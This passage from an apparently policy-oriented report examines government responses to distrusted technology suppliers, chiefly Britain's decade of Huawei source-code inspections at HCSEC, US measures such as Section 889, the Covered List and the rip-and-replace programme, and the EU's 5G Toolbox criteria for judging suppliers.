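The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) attributes the administration's preference for the FCC to "breadth, speed, flexibility and resilience". The Kaspersky case lasted almost three years, so the preference for speed is easy to understand. The Commerce Department's slower approach has advantages, though. The department had to explain to Kaspersky what was wrong and consider the company's reply, and in response to public comments it dropped four of the six car technologies it had first considered.

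The FCC's approach may also run into legal trouble. The agency can add something to the list only after another body finds that it poses a security risk, and some lawyers think the FCC has already exceeded its authority. Its control over devices also depends largely on their radio signals. Antivirus software emits none, so the Commerce Department's power would still be the more natural one to use against another company like Kaspersky.

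Congress may go further on cars than the Department did. On 3 December 2026, four lawmakers from both parties announced a deal on the Connected Vehicle Security Act, which would ban the import, manufacture and sale of connected vehicles and related technology linked to China. The bill also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea, and its restrictions would start in January 2027 (Vimal, 2026, *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries*). Neither chamber had passed it when the deal was announced.

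Congress did something similar with Kaspersky in 2017, when it followed the DHS directive with a broader law. A law would also be harder to undo than the Commerce Department's rule, which depends on an emergency that the president must renew every year. The bill's sponsors talk about spying, but also about saving jobs and stopping subsidised Chinese cars from undercutting American ones. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), Representative Debbie Dingell, one of the four sponsors, argues for the ban entirely on those economic grounds.

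## Britain's inspection of Huawei's code

The US Commerce Department rejected Kaspersky's offer of continuous outside review. Britain had already tried something similar with Huawei, whose equipment had been in British fixed-line networks since 2005. From 2010, security-cleared engineers in Banbury, Oxfordshire, read Huawei's source code and reported many flaws to the government and the phone companies. Officials blamed the flaws on bad engineering, not on the Chinese state. In July 2020 the government ordered Huawei out of Britain's 5G networks anyway, mainly because new American sanctions would make its future equipment much harder to trust.

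### The evaluation centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned the centre and paid for it, but officials controlled who could work there. Permanent staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and new recruits worked under escort until they got it, usually for about six months. Three recruits failed the vetting in 2017 and had to leave. At the end of 2018 the centre had 38 staff.

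They examined individual products, aiming to cover every relevant one at least once every two years. They also tested combinations of products as particular phone companies had set them up. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that protects British networks, decided which products were relevant.

From 2012, the centre reported each flaw to the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. Huawei needed the reports to fix the flaws, but they also gave a distrusted supplier a list of weaknesses in British networks. In 2019 officials held back the full details of one nationally significant flaw until Britain had assessed the danger and reduced it.

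In 2014 the government added an Oversight Board, chaired by the head of the NCSC. A senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from Huawei, the government, the centre and the phone companies BT and Vodafone. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could settle disagreements, according to the terms of reference in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018). The members agreed unanimously on all four reports from 2018 to 2021, so Huawei's own representatives endorsed some harsh criticism of the company.

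The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked every year whether Huawei's headquarters could interfere with the centre, and found no major concerns. But the arrangement still depended on Huawei's cooperation. The letter giving the director authority over the centre's money and staff lapsed in December 2020, and Huawei was late in replacing it. In its *Annual Report 2021* (2021), the HCSEC Oversight Board also complained that a contractual matter had limited which products the NCSC could choose to inspect.

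### Matching the source to the binaries

The inspectors needed to confirm that the source code they were reading had produced the binaries running in British networks. They first tried in 2011 but failed because Huawei had not sent them all the code. A team at its headquarters had been selecting only the code for features that British phone companies had bought. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*, Huawei promised in December 2016 to provide everything and appears to have done so since 2017.

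For about six years, some of Britain's best-placed inspectors worked from incomplete source code. During that time, the HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* assured the government that Britain had sufficiently mitigated any risks from Huawei.

Having the full code wasn't enough, because Huawei's own engineers could not reliably build the same binary twice. The NCSC and the centre asked Huawei to analyse four products, and the centre's staff then worked with Huawei's engineers to correct the build process. By the 2018 report, they had managed a repeatable build of only one, a piece of broadband equipment. Phone companies could not install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks didn't have.

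The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* describes the problems inspectors found in how Huawei built its software. Huawei used virtual machines (simulated computers) that still contained source code and other leftovers from earlier builds. Some of its build tools were long out of date, and some could produce different results from the same input. Components with the same version number could contain significantly different code. The centre had described many of these problems in 2016, but Huawei rejected its findings.

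The inspectors would accept a binary that differed from Huawei's as long as somebody could easily explain the differences, which is a looser standard than the byte-for-byte match that David Wheeler's compiler test requires. By the end of 2019 they had matched eight builds, which gave the NCSC confidence that they had inspected those particular products. But Huawei had treated each match as a special project for Britain, so the NCSC doubted that the matches would continue. Huawei promised to make all the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020 checkable this way.

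Huawei also had too many versions of its software. In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, which connects phones to the network, and the centre had to analyse each one. Huawei said all five belonged to a global product line, but the NCSC saw no evidence of this and so couldn't rely on inspections in other countries.

### Old components and unsafe code

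A successful match shows only that the inspectors have read the right code, and much of Huawei's code was poor. The centre compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station, the later of which was supposed to include Huawei's improvements. It looked at how they used OpenSSL, a free component that many programs use to encrypt communications. The earlier version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, from four releases, and 304 partial copies. If someone discovered a flaw in OpenSSL, Huawei's engineers would have had to find and repair every affected copy.

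The later version had only six full copies of OpenSSL and 17 partial ones. That was a big improvement, but the version still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

The centre also looked at how the base station copied data in memory. The standard C function for this, `memcpy`, copies as many bytes as the program specifies. If a program sets aside 16 bytes for a name and an attacker sends 200, `memcpy` will write the extra 184 over whatever comes next in memory. Attackers can sometimes use this to take control of the machine. A safer version of the function also takes the size of the available space and does not copy more than will fit.

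Huawei's own rules required programmers to use the safe functions. On one circuit board that handled traffic from outside, the inspectors found more than 5,000 direct uses of safe functions of this kind and more than 600 of unsafe ones. About 22% of the uses of functions that copy text were unsafe.

They also found lines like this in the source code:

```
#define SAFE_LIBRARY_memcpy(dest, destMax, src, count) memcpy(dest, src, count)
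```

The line makes the compiler replace the safe function with the unsafe one everywhere and discard `destMax`, the size of the available space. A reviewer reading the rest of the program would see the safe function's name and might assume the check was happening. Another line keeps the safe function but always gives it the amount of data as the size of the available space, so the check can never fail. The board concluded that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

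Many of Huawei's circuit boards also ran an old operating system from another company. All the programs on a board shared memory, so a flaw in one could expose the others. The system's maker was due to end mainstream support in 2020, but Huawei's products would remain in use longer. The NCSC spotted the problem before Huawei did, and another 18 months passed before work began in the networks. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the phone companies had updated or replaced 17% of the affected boards. They dealt with another 35% in 2020, when a further 23% reached the end of their supported life.

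In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the phone companies. The issues included default passwords and flaws that could let an attacker shut down equipment. The number rose significantly in 2019. The NCSC attributed the rise to better inspection and some especially badly written components, and did not think Huawei's products were getting worse.

Huawei accepted the criticism in 2018 and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its engineering. But when the board asked for a plan to repair the 4G base station, Huawei sent a document that mainly described its existing processes and what they were meant to achieve. The NCSC gave Huawei another four weeks and saw no substantive progress.

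### The board's verdicts

The board's conclusions became much less reassuring once the inspectors understood how Huawei built its software:

| Report | Products examined in the previous year | Matching of source to binaries | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 27 | One repeatable build, not yet in use | "Limited assurance" |
| 2019 | 39 | Still not possible on a useful scale | "Limited assurance", with no material progress |
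| 2020 | 42 | Eight builds | "Limited assurance", with limited progress |
| 2021 | 24 | Eight builds | No overall improvement in quality, but sustained progress on specific problems |

"Limited assurance" meant that the board could not fully assure the government that Britain could manage the risks from Huawei over the long term, not that the board had found an attack. In 2020 the board added that British networks were no more vulnerable than the year before.

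The 2021 report did not repeat the phrase. It praised Huawei for fixing every vulnerability the centre had reported in 2020, and the NCSC expected to offer better assurance once Parliament passed a new telecoms security law. But the centre still found signs of the same underlying problems in how Huawei wrote software.

### Bad engineering or sabotage

The NCSC said in both 2019 and 2020 that it did not believe the defects resulted from Chinese state interference. It attributed them to a lack of basic engineering competence and said many kinds of attacker could exploit them. Ian Levy, the NCSC's technical director, called Huawei's engineering "very, very shoddy" and compared it to work from 2000, according to BetaNews' *Huawei's 'shoddy' security could mean it is banned from sensitive parts* (2019).

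The pattern of defects supports this judgement. A spy agency would usually want a backdoor that only it could use, whereas anyone could look up an OpenSSL flaw from 2006. Much of the mess in the code also made Huawei's own work harder, and 304 partial copies of the same component would be of no obvious use to Chinese intelligence.

But a judgement about the general pattern can't show that every individual flaw was accidental. Suppose a Huawei programmer working for Chinese intelligence removed a single check on the length of incoming messages. The inspectors might find the gap among dozens of honest mistakes of the same kind and report it. Huawei would apologise and fix it, and nobody would have reason to suspect that it was deliberate. The NCSC wanted to trace the finished binary back to the code and the people who wrote it, but Huawei's records were often too poor. Even a perfect record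 would only identify the programmer, not prove what they intended.

A case from 2019 shows how hard it can be to tell a mistake from a backdoor. The centre found critical flaws in Huawei's broadband equipment, serious enough that phone companies had to take extraordinary measures to protect their networks. Huawei patched them on time, but the patch also added a command that turned off the product's extra layers of protection. That is close to what many people imagine a backdoor to be. The NCSC blamed it on Huawei's poor repair processes and "a complete lack of security awareness". That may well be right, since a programmer could add such a command to make testing easier, but the board's report gives no evidence about who added it or why.

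Huawei read far too much into the NCSC's judgement. The board had attributed the defects it found to bad engineering, and in its 2019 report it said it couldn't be confident that it had inspected the code actually in use. Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, responded by claiming that the report confirmed that Huawei's equipment had no backdoors (Huawei, 2019), a conclusion the board had not drawn.

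Some critics thought the inspectors were too hard on Huawei. Gilmore (2020), in *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*, argued that they were finding security problems typical of the whole industry. The board's reports can't settle this, because they measured Huawei against good industry practice and included no similar inspection of its main rivals, Ericsson and Nokia. Still, ten known flaws in a product's encryption software are a problem whatever its competitors are doing. The board also seems optimistic in regarding the ability to match source to binaries as a normal by-product of modern engineering, since Russ Cox observed in 2023 that almost nobody makes this comparison even for open-source software.

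### What ten years of access established

The inspections probably made British networks safer. Phone companies learned about hundreds of weaknesses, and officials knew Huawei's equipment well enough to tell the company how to repair it. As far as the NCSC knew in 2020, nobody had exploited the vulnerabilities in Britain. But Huawei was much better at fixing the problems inspectors pointed out than at changing the way it worked, so similar problems kept appearing.

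The absence of a known backdoor is weaker evidence. About 40 people examined an enormous amount of code, and they relied on automated tools to scan it all. A product they checked every two years could receive many updates in between. They had matched only eight builds by the end of 2019. A clever saboteur could also have disguised a backdoor as one of the hundreds of bugs they found. Their work makes a crude and widespread backdoor less likely, but it is little evidence against a subtle one in a single product.

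Inspection also couldn't show how Huawei would respond to an order from Beijing, and British officials never treated it as a substitute for limiting the company's role. "We've always treated them as a 'high risk vendor'", Levy wrote in a January 2020 blog post quoted in the South China Morning Post's *British cybersecurity officials publicise distrust of Huawei*. In this report, a high-risk supplier is one that a government distrusts partly on non-technical grounds, such as the laws the supplier is subject to.

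That month the government barred high-risk suppliers from the core of the 5G network, its most sensitive part. It also limited them to 35% of the access network, which connects phones and other devices to the core. Phone companies could use a high-risk supplier's equipment only if the NCSC had approved a plan for managing the risk. Huawei was the only company with such a plan, and the centre in Banbury was a fundamental part of it.

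### The American chip rule

The policy lasted less than six months before American sanctions undermined it. The United States had put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, restricting the company's access to American technology. But the restrictions mostly applied to products whose content was more than 25% American technology. Huawei had also stockpiled parts and replaced some American chips with ones designed by its subsidiary HiSilicon. The NCSC thought it could cope with these changes.

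On 15 May 2020 the United States extended the restrictions to chips that Huawei had helped to design, if the factory making them, anywhere in the world, used equipment based on American technology. Almost all advanced chip factories relied on such equipment. In its analysis of the new rule, the NCSC considered two ways Huawei might lawfully keep supplying Britain if the rule stayed in force.

Huawei could redesign its products around general-purpose chips from other companies. This would be a major engineering job for important components, and the NCSC had little confidence, based on Huawei's record, that the company could do it safely. The United States could also easily extend the sanctions to those chips.

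Huawei or its partners could instead try to make chips without American technology. They would have to rush to recreate design software and factory equipment that had taken decades to develop. The inspectors would then have to examine the unfamiliar tools as well as the products made with them. The NCSC thought it might be impossible to gain confidence in either.

The sanctions also disrupted the inspections. The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on the Entity List, so the new rule appeared to prevent Huawei from sending the centre affected equipment, designs or binaries. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a separate company that was not on the list, although Huawei still owned it indirectly.

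The government's reason for changing its mind was therefore not a new discovery about Huawei by the inspectors. Their earlier findings did matter, because a company with a better engineering record might have persuaded the NCSC that it could redesign its products safely. But the board had no input into the decision and published its 2020 report two months later.

### The removal order

On 14 July 2020 the government announced three changes, set out in the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*:

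- Phone companies could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December 2020.
- They had to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.
- Companies building full-fibre broadband networks should stop buying new Huawei equipment after a transition that the government expected to last no more than two years.

Broadband companies got more time because Nokia was then the only other large supplier of fibre access equipment in Britain. The NCSC thought depending entirely on one supplier would probably be more dangerous than using Huawei for a while longer.

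The NCSC's published analysis explains the ban on new equipment much better than it explains the removal of old equipment. The NCSC was concerned about products that Huawei would have to redesign, and it was still willing to manage the risks from 5G equipment made before the new rule. It also rejected quickly removing Huawei from all fixed and mobile networks, arguing that so much disruption would threaten the networks' reliability and leave phone companies almost no capacity to improve their defences against other attackers. The seven-year deadline avoided that rush, but it still meant removing equipment that the NCSC had been prepared to keep.

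Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, estimated that the year's decisions on Huawei could delay 5G by two to three years and raise its cost by up to £2 billion, The Canary reported. Some Conservative MPs wanted Huawei out sooner. BT and Vodafone had warned that they would need at least five years, according to ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn*.

Parliament passed the telecoms security law in 2021, and in October 2022 the government used it to make the 2027 deadline legally binding on phone companies. They now have about a year left to meet it.

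The public has learned much less about the inspections since the government made its decision. The 2021 report was the last to appear for at least two years. Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, decided not to publish the next one, according to a Telegraph story summarised in City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*. Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* reported that it was unclear whether the board was still producing reports, although the centre was still operating in Banbury.

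## The American removal of Huawei equipment

Britain inspected Huawei's products for ten years before ordering the company out of its 5G networks. A US congressional committee had concluded by 2012 that inspection would not work and that American companies should buy from other suppliers. Congress stopped the federal government from buying much of Huawei's equipment in 2018, and in 2020 it agreed to pay small phone and internet companies to replace what they had already installed. Most of them had until May 2026 to finish, but by mid-June they had completed fewer than half the projects.

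### The House committee's report

The House Intelligence Committee began investigating Huawei and ZTE in November 2011 because they were the two largest Chinese companies trying to sell critical network equipment in the United States. The committee concluded in its report of 8 October 2012 that they "cannot be trusted to be free of foreign state influence". It urged federal agencies and their contractors to keep both companies out of sensitive systems, and encouraged private network operators to find other suppliers. The committee made no explicit finding of wrongdoing, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas in its ruling in *Huawei Technologies USA, Inc. et al v. United States of America* (2020), a lawsuit that Huawei later brought.

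Much of the committee's case was that Huawei had not adequately answered its questions, such as how the company dealt with the Chinese government and what the Communist Party committee inside it did. This was a fair reason not to buy from Huawei, since a company that won't explain who influences it is a poor choice to build a phone network. But the vague answers weren't evidence of what was inside Huawei's routers. Huawei may also have had domestic political reasons for not discussing the Party with a foreign legislature.

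The committee also said it had received internal Huawei documents that appeared authentic, about "special network services" for a customer that an employee believed to be an elite cyber-warfare unit of the Chinese military, Security Magazine reported from a draft. If the employee was right, foreign buyers had reason to worry. But phone companies in many countries sell services to their own armed forces, and the documents as described don't show Huawei helping that unit attack anyone.

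The committee put further information in a classified annex, saying that publishing it would endanger national security. The annex may have been much more damning than the public report, but outsiders could not judge it, nor could Huawei respond to it.

Huawei, ZTE and Chinese officials rejected the report within two days (Burt, 2012, *Huawei, ZTE, China Strike Back at US Spying Claims*). Huawei said it had cooperated with the investigation and accused the committee of deciding the outcome in advance.

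The committee also considered letting Huawei sell equipment that had passed security tests. It rejected the idea because the American phone network was too big and complicated, the available tests were too limited, and the suppliers would pay for them. It warned that a flawed test could create "a false sense of security". That warning looks justified in hindsight, because inspectors at the British inspection centre, which Huawei was already paying for, worked from incomplete source code for a long time.

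### Section 889

The committee's recommendations were not binding, and small carriers kept buying Huawei's equipment. Congress first acted in December 2017, in the same defence act that banned Kaspersky from federal computers. The act barred the Defense Department from relying on Huawei or ZTE equipment for nuclear deterrence and homeland defence without a waiver.

Section 889 of the next year's defence act, which became law on 13 August 2018, applied to every executive agency. It contains three prohibitions:

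- From August 2019, agencies could not buy any system in which Huawei or ZTE equipment was a substantial or essential component, or critical technology.
- From August 2020, they could not sign contracts with companies that used such systems.
- From August 2020, they could not spend federal loans or grants on such systems.

The law exempts equipment that cannot redirect or read users' data. A Huawei power supply would presumably be exempt, but a router would not. Section 889 also restricts products from Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera, three Chinese makers of cameras and radios.

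Earlier versions of the bill listed Congress's reasons. Six intelligence chiefs had indicated at a Senate hearing in February 2018 that they would not use Huawei or ZTE products, much as intelligence chiefs had done with Kaspersky the year before. ZTE had pleaded guilty in 2017 to conspiring to ship American goods illegally to Iran, an offense unrelated to backdoors, and had paid a penalty of $892 million.

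The most serious of the bill's findings cited a 2013 remark by Michael Hayden, a former head of both the CIA and the NSA, that Huawei had "shared with the Chinese state intimate and extensive knowledge" of foreign phone networks it worked on. If this is true, Huawei betrayed its customers without needing a backdoor, because a company that helps build a network learns its layout and weaknesses. But the bill gave no evidence for the remark, and Congress left all of these findings out of the final law.

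### The African Union's headquarters

Journalists published more specific allegations between 2018 and 2020. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that computers at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa had sent data to servers in Shanghai every night for five years. China had paid for the building, and a Chinese company had built it. An Australian research institute later pointed out that Huawei had supplied much of the building's computer and network equipment. Chinese officials called the story absurd, the head of the African Union's commission also dismissed it, and Huawei denied that its equipment had leaked any data.

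If Le Monde's unnamed sources were right, somebody in China spied on the African Union on a large scale. But the sources did not trace the data transfers to a hidden function in a Huawei product. Anyone who had installed or maintained the network could have set up the transfers with an ordinary administrator's password. If Huawei's staff did so, that would be damning evidence against the company, but an inspector could still have read all of Huawei's source code without finding anything wrong.

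### Vodafone's routers in Italy

The Vodafone case is better documented. In April 2019 Bloomberg published a story, reprinted by TechCentral, based partly on Vodafone's internal security papers from 2009 and 2011. Vodafone started buying home internet routers from Huawei for its Italian customers in 2008. By October 2009 it had listed 26 unfixed bugs in them, six of which it rated critical. It also wanted Huawei to remove or disable telnet, an old tool for controlling a device remotely by typing commands. Vodafone considered telnet a backdoor.

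Vodafone Italy investigated further in early 2011, and an outside contractor identified telnet as the greatest concern. Vodafone told Huawei to remove it, and Huawei said it had. When Vodafone tested the routers again, it could still start the telnet service. Huawei then refused to remove telnet completely, saying it needed the service to set up and test the routers during manufacturing, but offered to switch it off afterwards. Bryan Littlefair, Vodafone's chief information security officer, wrote that Huawei had agreed to remove the code, then tried to hide it, and was now refusing to remove it.

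According to Reuters' *Vodafone found security flaws in Huawei equipment in 2011, 2012*, Huawei described telnet as a diagnostic function common across the industry and denied hiding backdoors. Vodafone said that nobody could have reached the telnet service from the internet, that Huawei had fixed the problems at the time, and that it had found no evidence of unauthorised access. People involved in the discussions told Bloomberg that the flaws lasted beyond 2012 and also affected Vodafone's networks in Britain, Germany, Spain and Portugal.

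Vodafone's 2011 papers are better evidence of Huawei's behaviour than Vodafone's 2019 statement is. Littlefair wrote at the time and had no obvious reason to exaggerate, whereas by 2019 Vodafone relied heavily on Huawei and was campaigning against a European ban. If the papers are accurate, Huawei misled a major customer about a function the customer had told it to remove, which is a good reason to distrust its assurances. But this is poor evidence of espionage, because an engineer who wanted to keep a convenient factory tool might have done the same. Stefano Zanero, a computer security researcher in Milan, told Bloomberg that the flaws had all the characteristics of backdoors, including deniability, but that nobody can say for certain whether something is a backdoor.

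### Access through police interception

In February 2020, American officials made the stronger claim that Huawei had built its equipment so that it could secretly use the wiretaps built into phone networks for the police, and had been able to do so for more than ten years. Police can use these taps to listen to calls when the law allows it. The phone company controls them, and the equipment's manufacturer is not supposed to be able to use them without the phone company's knowledge. Axios' *Huawei equipment has secret "back doors," U.S. officials claim* (2020) quotes a statement by Robert O'Brien, the national security adviser, that the government had evidence of Huawei's "capability secretly to access" private data in the systems it sells around the world.

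A secret way for Huawei to use the taps would be a backdoor in the sense used here. The taps themselves are not, because phone companies know about them and ITPro's *US officials claim Huawei embeds backdoors in its telecoms networks* explained that virtually all manufacturers include them. If the claim is true, it is the most serious of the public allegations about Huawei's products, since it would mean that the company deliberately built covert access into networks in many countries. O'Brien spoke only of a capability and didn't say that Huawei had listened to anybody.

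Huawei called the allegation "nothing but a smokescreen" and said it had never secretly accessed a phone network and could not do so, according to *The US says Huawei is spying through back doors*. Lin (2020), in *Senior Huawei Official Acknowledges Ability to Clandestinely Access Mobile Networks*, argued that a senior Huawei official had conceded in the original Wall Street Journal story that the company could. If Lin read the official correctly, Huawei contradicted itself, although conceding the ability is not an admission of spying.

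The United States did not publish its evidence. It kept the intelligence highly classified until late 2019, when it apparently shared details with allies including Britain and Germany, according to the Benton Institute's *US Officials Say Huawei Can Covertly Access Telecom Networks*. In January 2020 Britain still decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of its 5G access networks. British officials may have found the evidence unconvincing, or they may have believed it and thought they could manage the risk. The second explanation is quite plausible because they already treated Huawei as a high-risk supplier.

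According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), nobody had publicly confirmed a case of a state using a Huawei backdoor for espionage as of September 2026. Governments may know of one and be keeping it secret to protect their sources. But the public evidence against Huawei consists mainly of its exposure to pressure from the Chinese state, poor engineering, at least one episode of apparent dishonesty towards a customer, and claims that outsiders can't check.

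### Huawei's lawsuit

Huawei sued over section 889 in March 2019, arguing mainly that it was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial. Kaspersky had lost the same argument in the D.C. Circuit just over three months earlier. Huawei also pointed out in its complaint that the ban would remain even if officials established that the company had no connection to the Chinese government.

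Judge Amos Mazzant, of the federal district court in eastern Texas, ruled against Huawei on 18 February 2020, a week after O'Brien's claim appeared. The D.C. Circuit's decision did not bind a court in Texas, but Mazzant relied on it throughout and found the two laws "remarkably similar". He held that both were like a customer's decision to shop elsewhere. Huawei could still sell in about 170 other countries and regions, and to every private buyer in the United States, where it said it had 85 phone and internet companies as customers.

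The comparison with a customer fits Kaspersky's case better than Huawei's, because section 889 also stops the government from hiring companies that use Huawei equipment. Mazzant accepted that this might discourage other buyers from choosing Huawei, but treated that as an indirect effect that did not amount to punishment. In other respects, section 889 was narrower than the Kaspersky law, which banned every Kaspersky product, even those with a minor role or low risk.

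The lack of proof against Huawei helped the government, as it had in Kaspersky's case. Mazzant noted that the House committee could not conclusively establish wrongdoing, and took this as a sign that Congress had not declared Huawei guilty of anything. Some senators had wanted to punish the company, and one had said that the only fitting punishment would be "the death penalty", meaning putting Huawei out of business in the United States. Mazzant found such remarks troubling but held that a few senators did not speak for Congress.

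Huawei argued that Congress could have banned only equipment that failed independent security tests. Mazzant cited the House committee's doubts about testing and said Huawei had given the court no evidence that tests had improved since 2012. Huawei could have pointed to nine years of British inspections, but doing so might well have hurt its case, since the latest British report had offered only limited assurance.

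Some of Mazzant's other reasoning is less convincing. Huawei complained that the ban was permanent, and Mazzant replied that Congress passes a new defence act every year and that the Director of National Intelligence can grant waivers. But section 889 has no expiry date, so it stays in force unless Congress changes it. Mazzant also thought the law could encourage a wider variety of suppliers. It might where Huawei dominates, but excluding a large supplier can leave buyers with fewer choices, which is why Britain gave its broadband companies extra time to replace Huawei.

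As with Kaspersky, the court did not decide whether Huawei was dangerous.

### The covered list

Section 889 let private companies keep their Huawei equipment, and rural carriers depended on it for their networks. Congress addressed those carriers in the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, which became law in March 2020. The Act required the FCC, the communications regulator, to publish a list of equipment, now called the Covered List, and barred carriers from spending FCC subsidies on anything on it.

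The FCC needs a security finding before it can list a product, and section 889 counted as one. The FCC's first list, published in March 2021, named the same five Chinese companies as section 889. The FCC did not have to prove separately that their equipment contained anything harmful.

The restrictions on listed companies have since become much stricter. The FCC stopped approving new Huawei and ZTE equipment for sale in 2022, but companies could still sell older models it had already approved. In June 2026 the United States extended the ban to older equipment, according to *US widens China tech ban to include legacy Huawei, ZTE equipment* (Li, 2026). The next month the FCC voted to bar the sale of devices that contain critical hardware from listed Chinese companies, according to *美 FCC 通過新規，禁售涉國安風險中國製關鍵硬體* (TechNews, 2026). A device from a trusted brand can therefore be banned because of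 a part inside it.

In September 2026 the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Commerce Committee introduced a bill that would give lawmakers more oversight of the FCC's Covered List (Neenan, 2026, *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List*).

### The cost of replacement

The 2020 Act also created a programme, usually called "rip and replace", to reimburse smaller carriers for removing Huawei and ZTE equipment, destroying it and buying substitutes. Congress gave the programme $1.9 billion in December 2020. The carriers then submitted cost estimates, and the FCC approved $4.98 billion, leaving a shortfall of $3.08 billion.

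The FCC responded by offering each eligible carrier about 39.5% of its approved costs. A carrier with an approved estimate of $10 million had to find roughly $6 million elsewhere or leave some of the work undone. Many carriers reported that they could not finish, or in some cases start, without more money. Equipment that Congress considered a threat to national security stayed in use for years because Congress had not fully funded its removal.

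In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow from the Treasury the $3.08 billion still needed to replace the equipment, and the agency borrowed it in March 2025. It repaid the loan early, in September 2026, after an auction of radio frequencies raised $3.572 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026). The replacement still cost the government money, since it could have spent the auction revenue on something else.

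With full funding available, most carriers had until 8 May 2026 to finish. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), which the agency sent to Congress on 15 June, shows how far they had got:

| Measure | Progress by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Projects with all listed equipment removed, replaced and destroyed | 53 of 126 (42%) |
| Projects that had also completed the final paperwork | 12 of 126 |
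| Claims approved for payment | $1.49 billion, about 30% of approved costs |

The previous report, from December 2025, listed only 13 completed projects, so carriers had sped up a lot. The 42% figure is the share of projects that are fully complete. A carrier that has replaced 90 of its 100 radios still counts as unfinished, so the share of equipment removed could be considerably higher. The payments are also an imperfect guide to progress, because carriers may do the work well before they claim for it.

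Money was no longer the main obstacle. About 35% of the carriers that filed the latest progress updates reported trouble getting replacement equipment, twice the share six months earlier. About 15% were short of workers, a similar share blamed the weather, and 11% had problems with permits or site access. The FCC gave 26 companies more time on 1 May and four more soon afterwards. One of them, in Alaska, could not reach some of its sites in winter and spring, and another had found a migratory bird's nest on a tower, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*. The agency granted further extensions shortly before Neenan wrote in September.

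These figures exclude most of the work at Level 3 Communications, a larger company that the FCC originally turned down for lack of funds. The FCC later funded just under 30% of its approved costs, and the company's deadline is in May 2027. The final bill could also exceed $4.98 billion, because some carriers say prices have risen since they made their estimates. It is unclear whether the government would cover the difference.

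The FCC also has to make sure the old equipment is gone. In May 2026 it proposed a $14,000 fine for Stealth Communications, a carrier that had refused to let inspectors into two of its sites. In October a Utah broadband company paid $11,000 after admitting it could not confirm that it had properly destroyed its foreign equipment, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*.

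## European and German rules on supplier trustworthiness

Congress named Huawei and ZTE in its laws. In January 2020 the European Union instead agreed on general criteria for deciding which 5G equipment suppliers to distrust, and left each member state to apply them. National security is the member states' responsibility, so the EU could not simply order a company out of their networks. Germany wrote its own criteria into law in 2021. Under both sets of rules, a government can exclude a supplier without finding a backdoor.

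### The 5G Toolbox

In March 2019 the European Commission asked every EU member state to assess the risks to its 5G networks. That October the states published their combined findings as the *EU coordinated risk assessment of the cybersecurity of 5G networks* (2019). The NIS Cooperation Group, which consists of the member states, the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, then recommended measures in *Cybersecurity of 5G networks* (2020), usually called the 5G Toolbox.

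The Toolbox works mainly through phone companies, because EU telecoms law put security duties on them and did not apply directly to equipment makers. A government that follows it restricts what operators such as Vodafone or Orange may install, and Huawei loses sales as a result.

Eight of its measures are "strategic". They fall into four groups:

- Governments should have the power to ban equipment or attach conditions before phone companies install it, and should audit those companies.
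- Governments should assess each supplier and restrict high-risk ones, excluding them from sensitive parts of the network where necessary. They should also limit what phone companies outsource.
- Each phone company should use several suppliers, and each country should have a reasonable balance of them.
- The EU should screen foreign investment, act against unfairly subsidised imports and pay for European research.

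The other 11 measures are technical, and most are good practice regardless of who made the equipment. For example, phone companies should track every software change and run their network control centres inside the EU. Under one measure, phone companies should, where possible, avoid giving high-risk suppliers remote access after delivery. If they need a supplier's help to end an outage, they should check who is connecting and record what that person does.

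The Cooperation Group wrote that technical measures alone could not deal with the risk of interference by a foreign state. The US Commerce Department later argued similarly about Kaspersky's safeguards.

The strictest rules apply to the most sensitive parts of the network. The group rated the core as critical because a compromise there could affect the whole network. It rated base stations one step lower, but still recommended restricting high-risk suppliers there. Britain, which was about to leave the EU, made a similar distinction the week the Toolbox appeared, when it barred Huawei from the core and capped its share of the access network. The distinction between core and access may not last, because the group expected some core functions to move closer to the base stations.

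### How to judge a supplier

The Toolbox takes its criteria from the 2019 risk assessment. A government should consider three things:

1. **Interference.** How likely is a non-EU country to interfere with the supplier? Warning signs include strong links between the supplier and that country's government, and the supplier's ownership. The country's laws matter too, especially if it lacks legislative or democratic checks or has no security or data protection agreement with the EU. So does its ability to apply pressure in any other way, including through the place where the supplier makes its equipment.
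2. **Supply.** Can the supplier be relied on to keep delivering?
3. **Quality.** How good are the supplier's products and security practices, and how well does it control its own suppliers?

The interference criterion concerns whether a government can compel a supplier, so a company can't do much about it. Even if Huawei rewrote all its software, it would still be subject to Chinese law.

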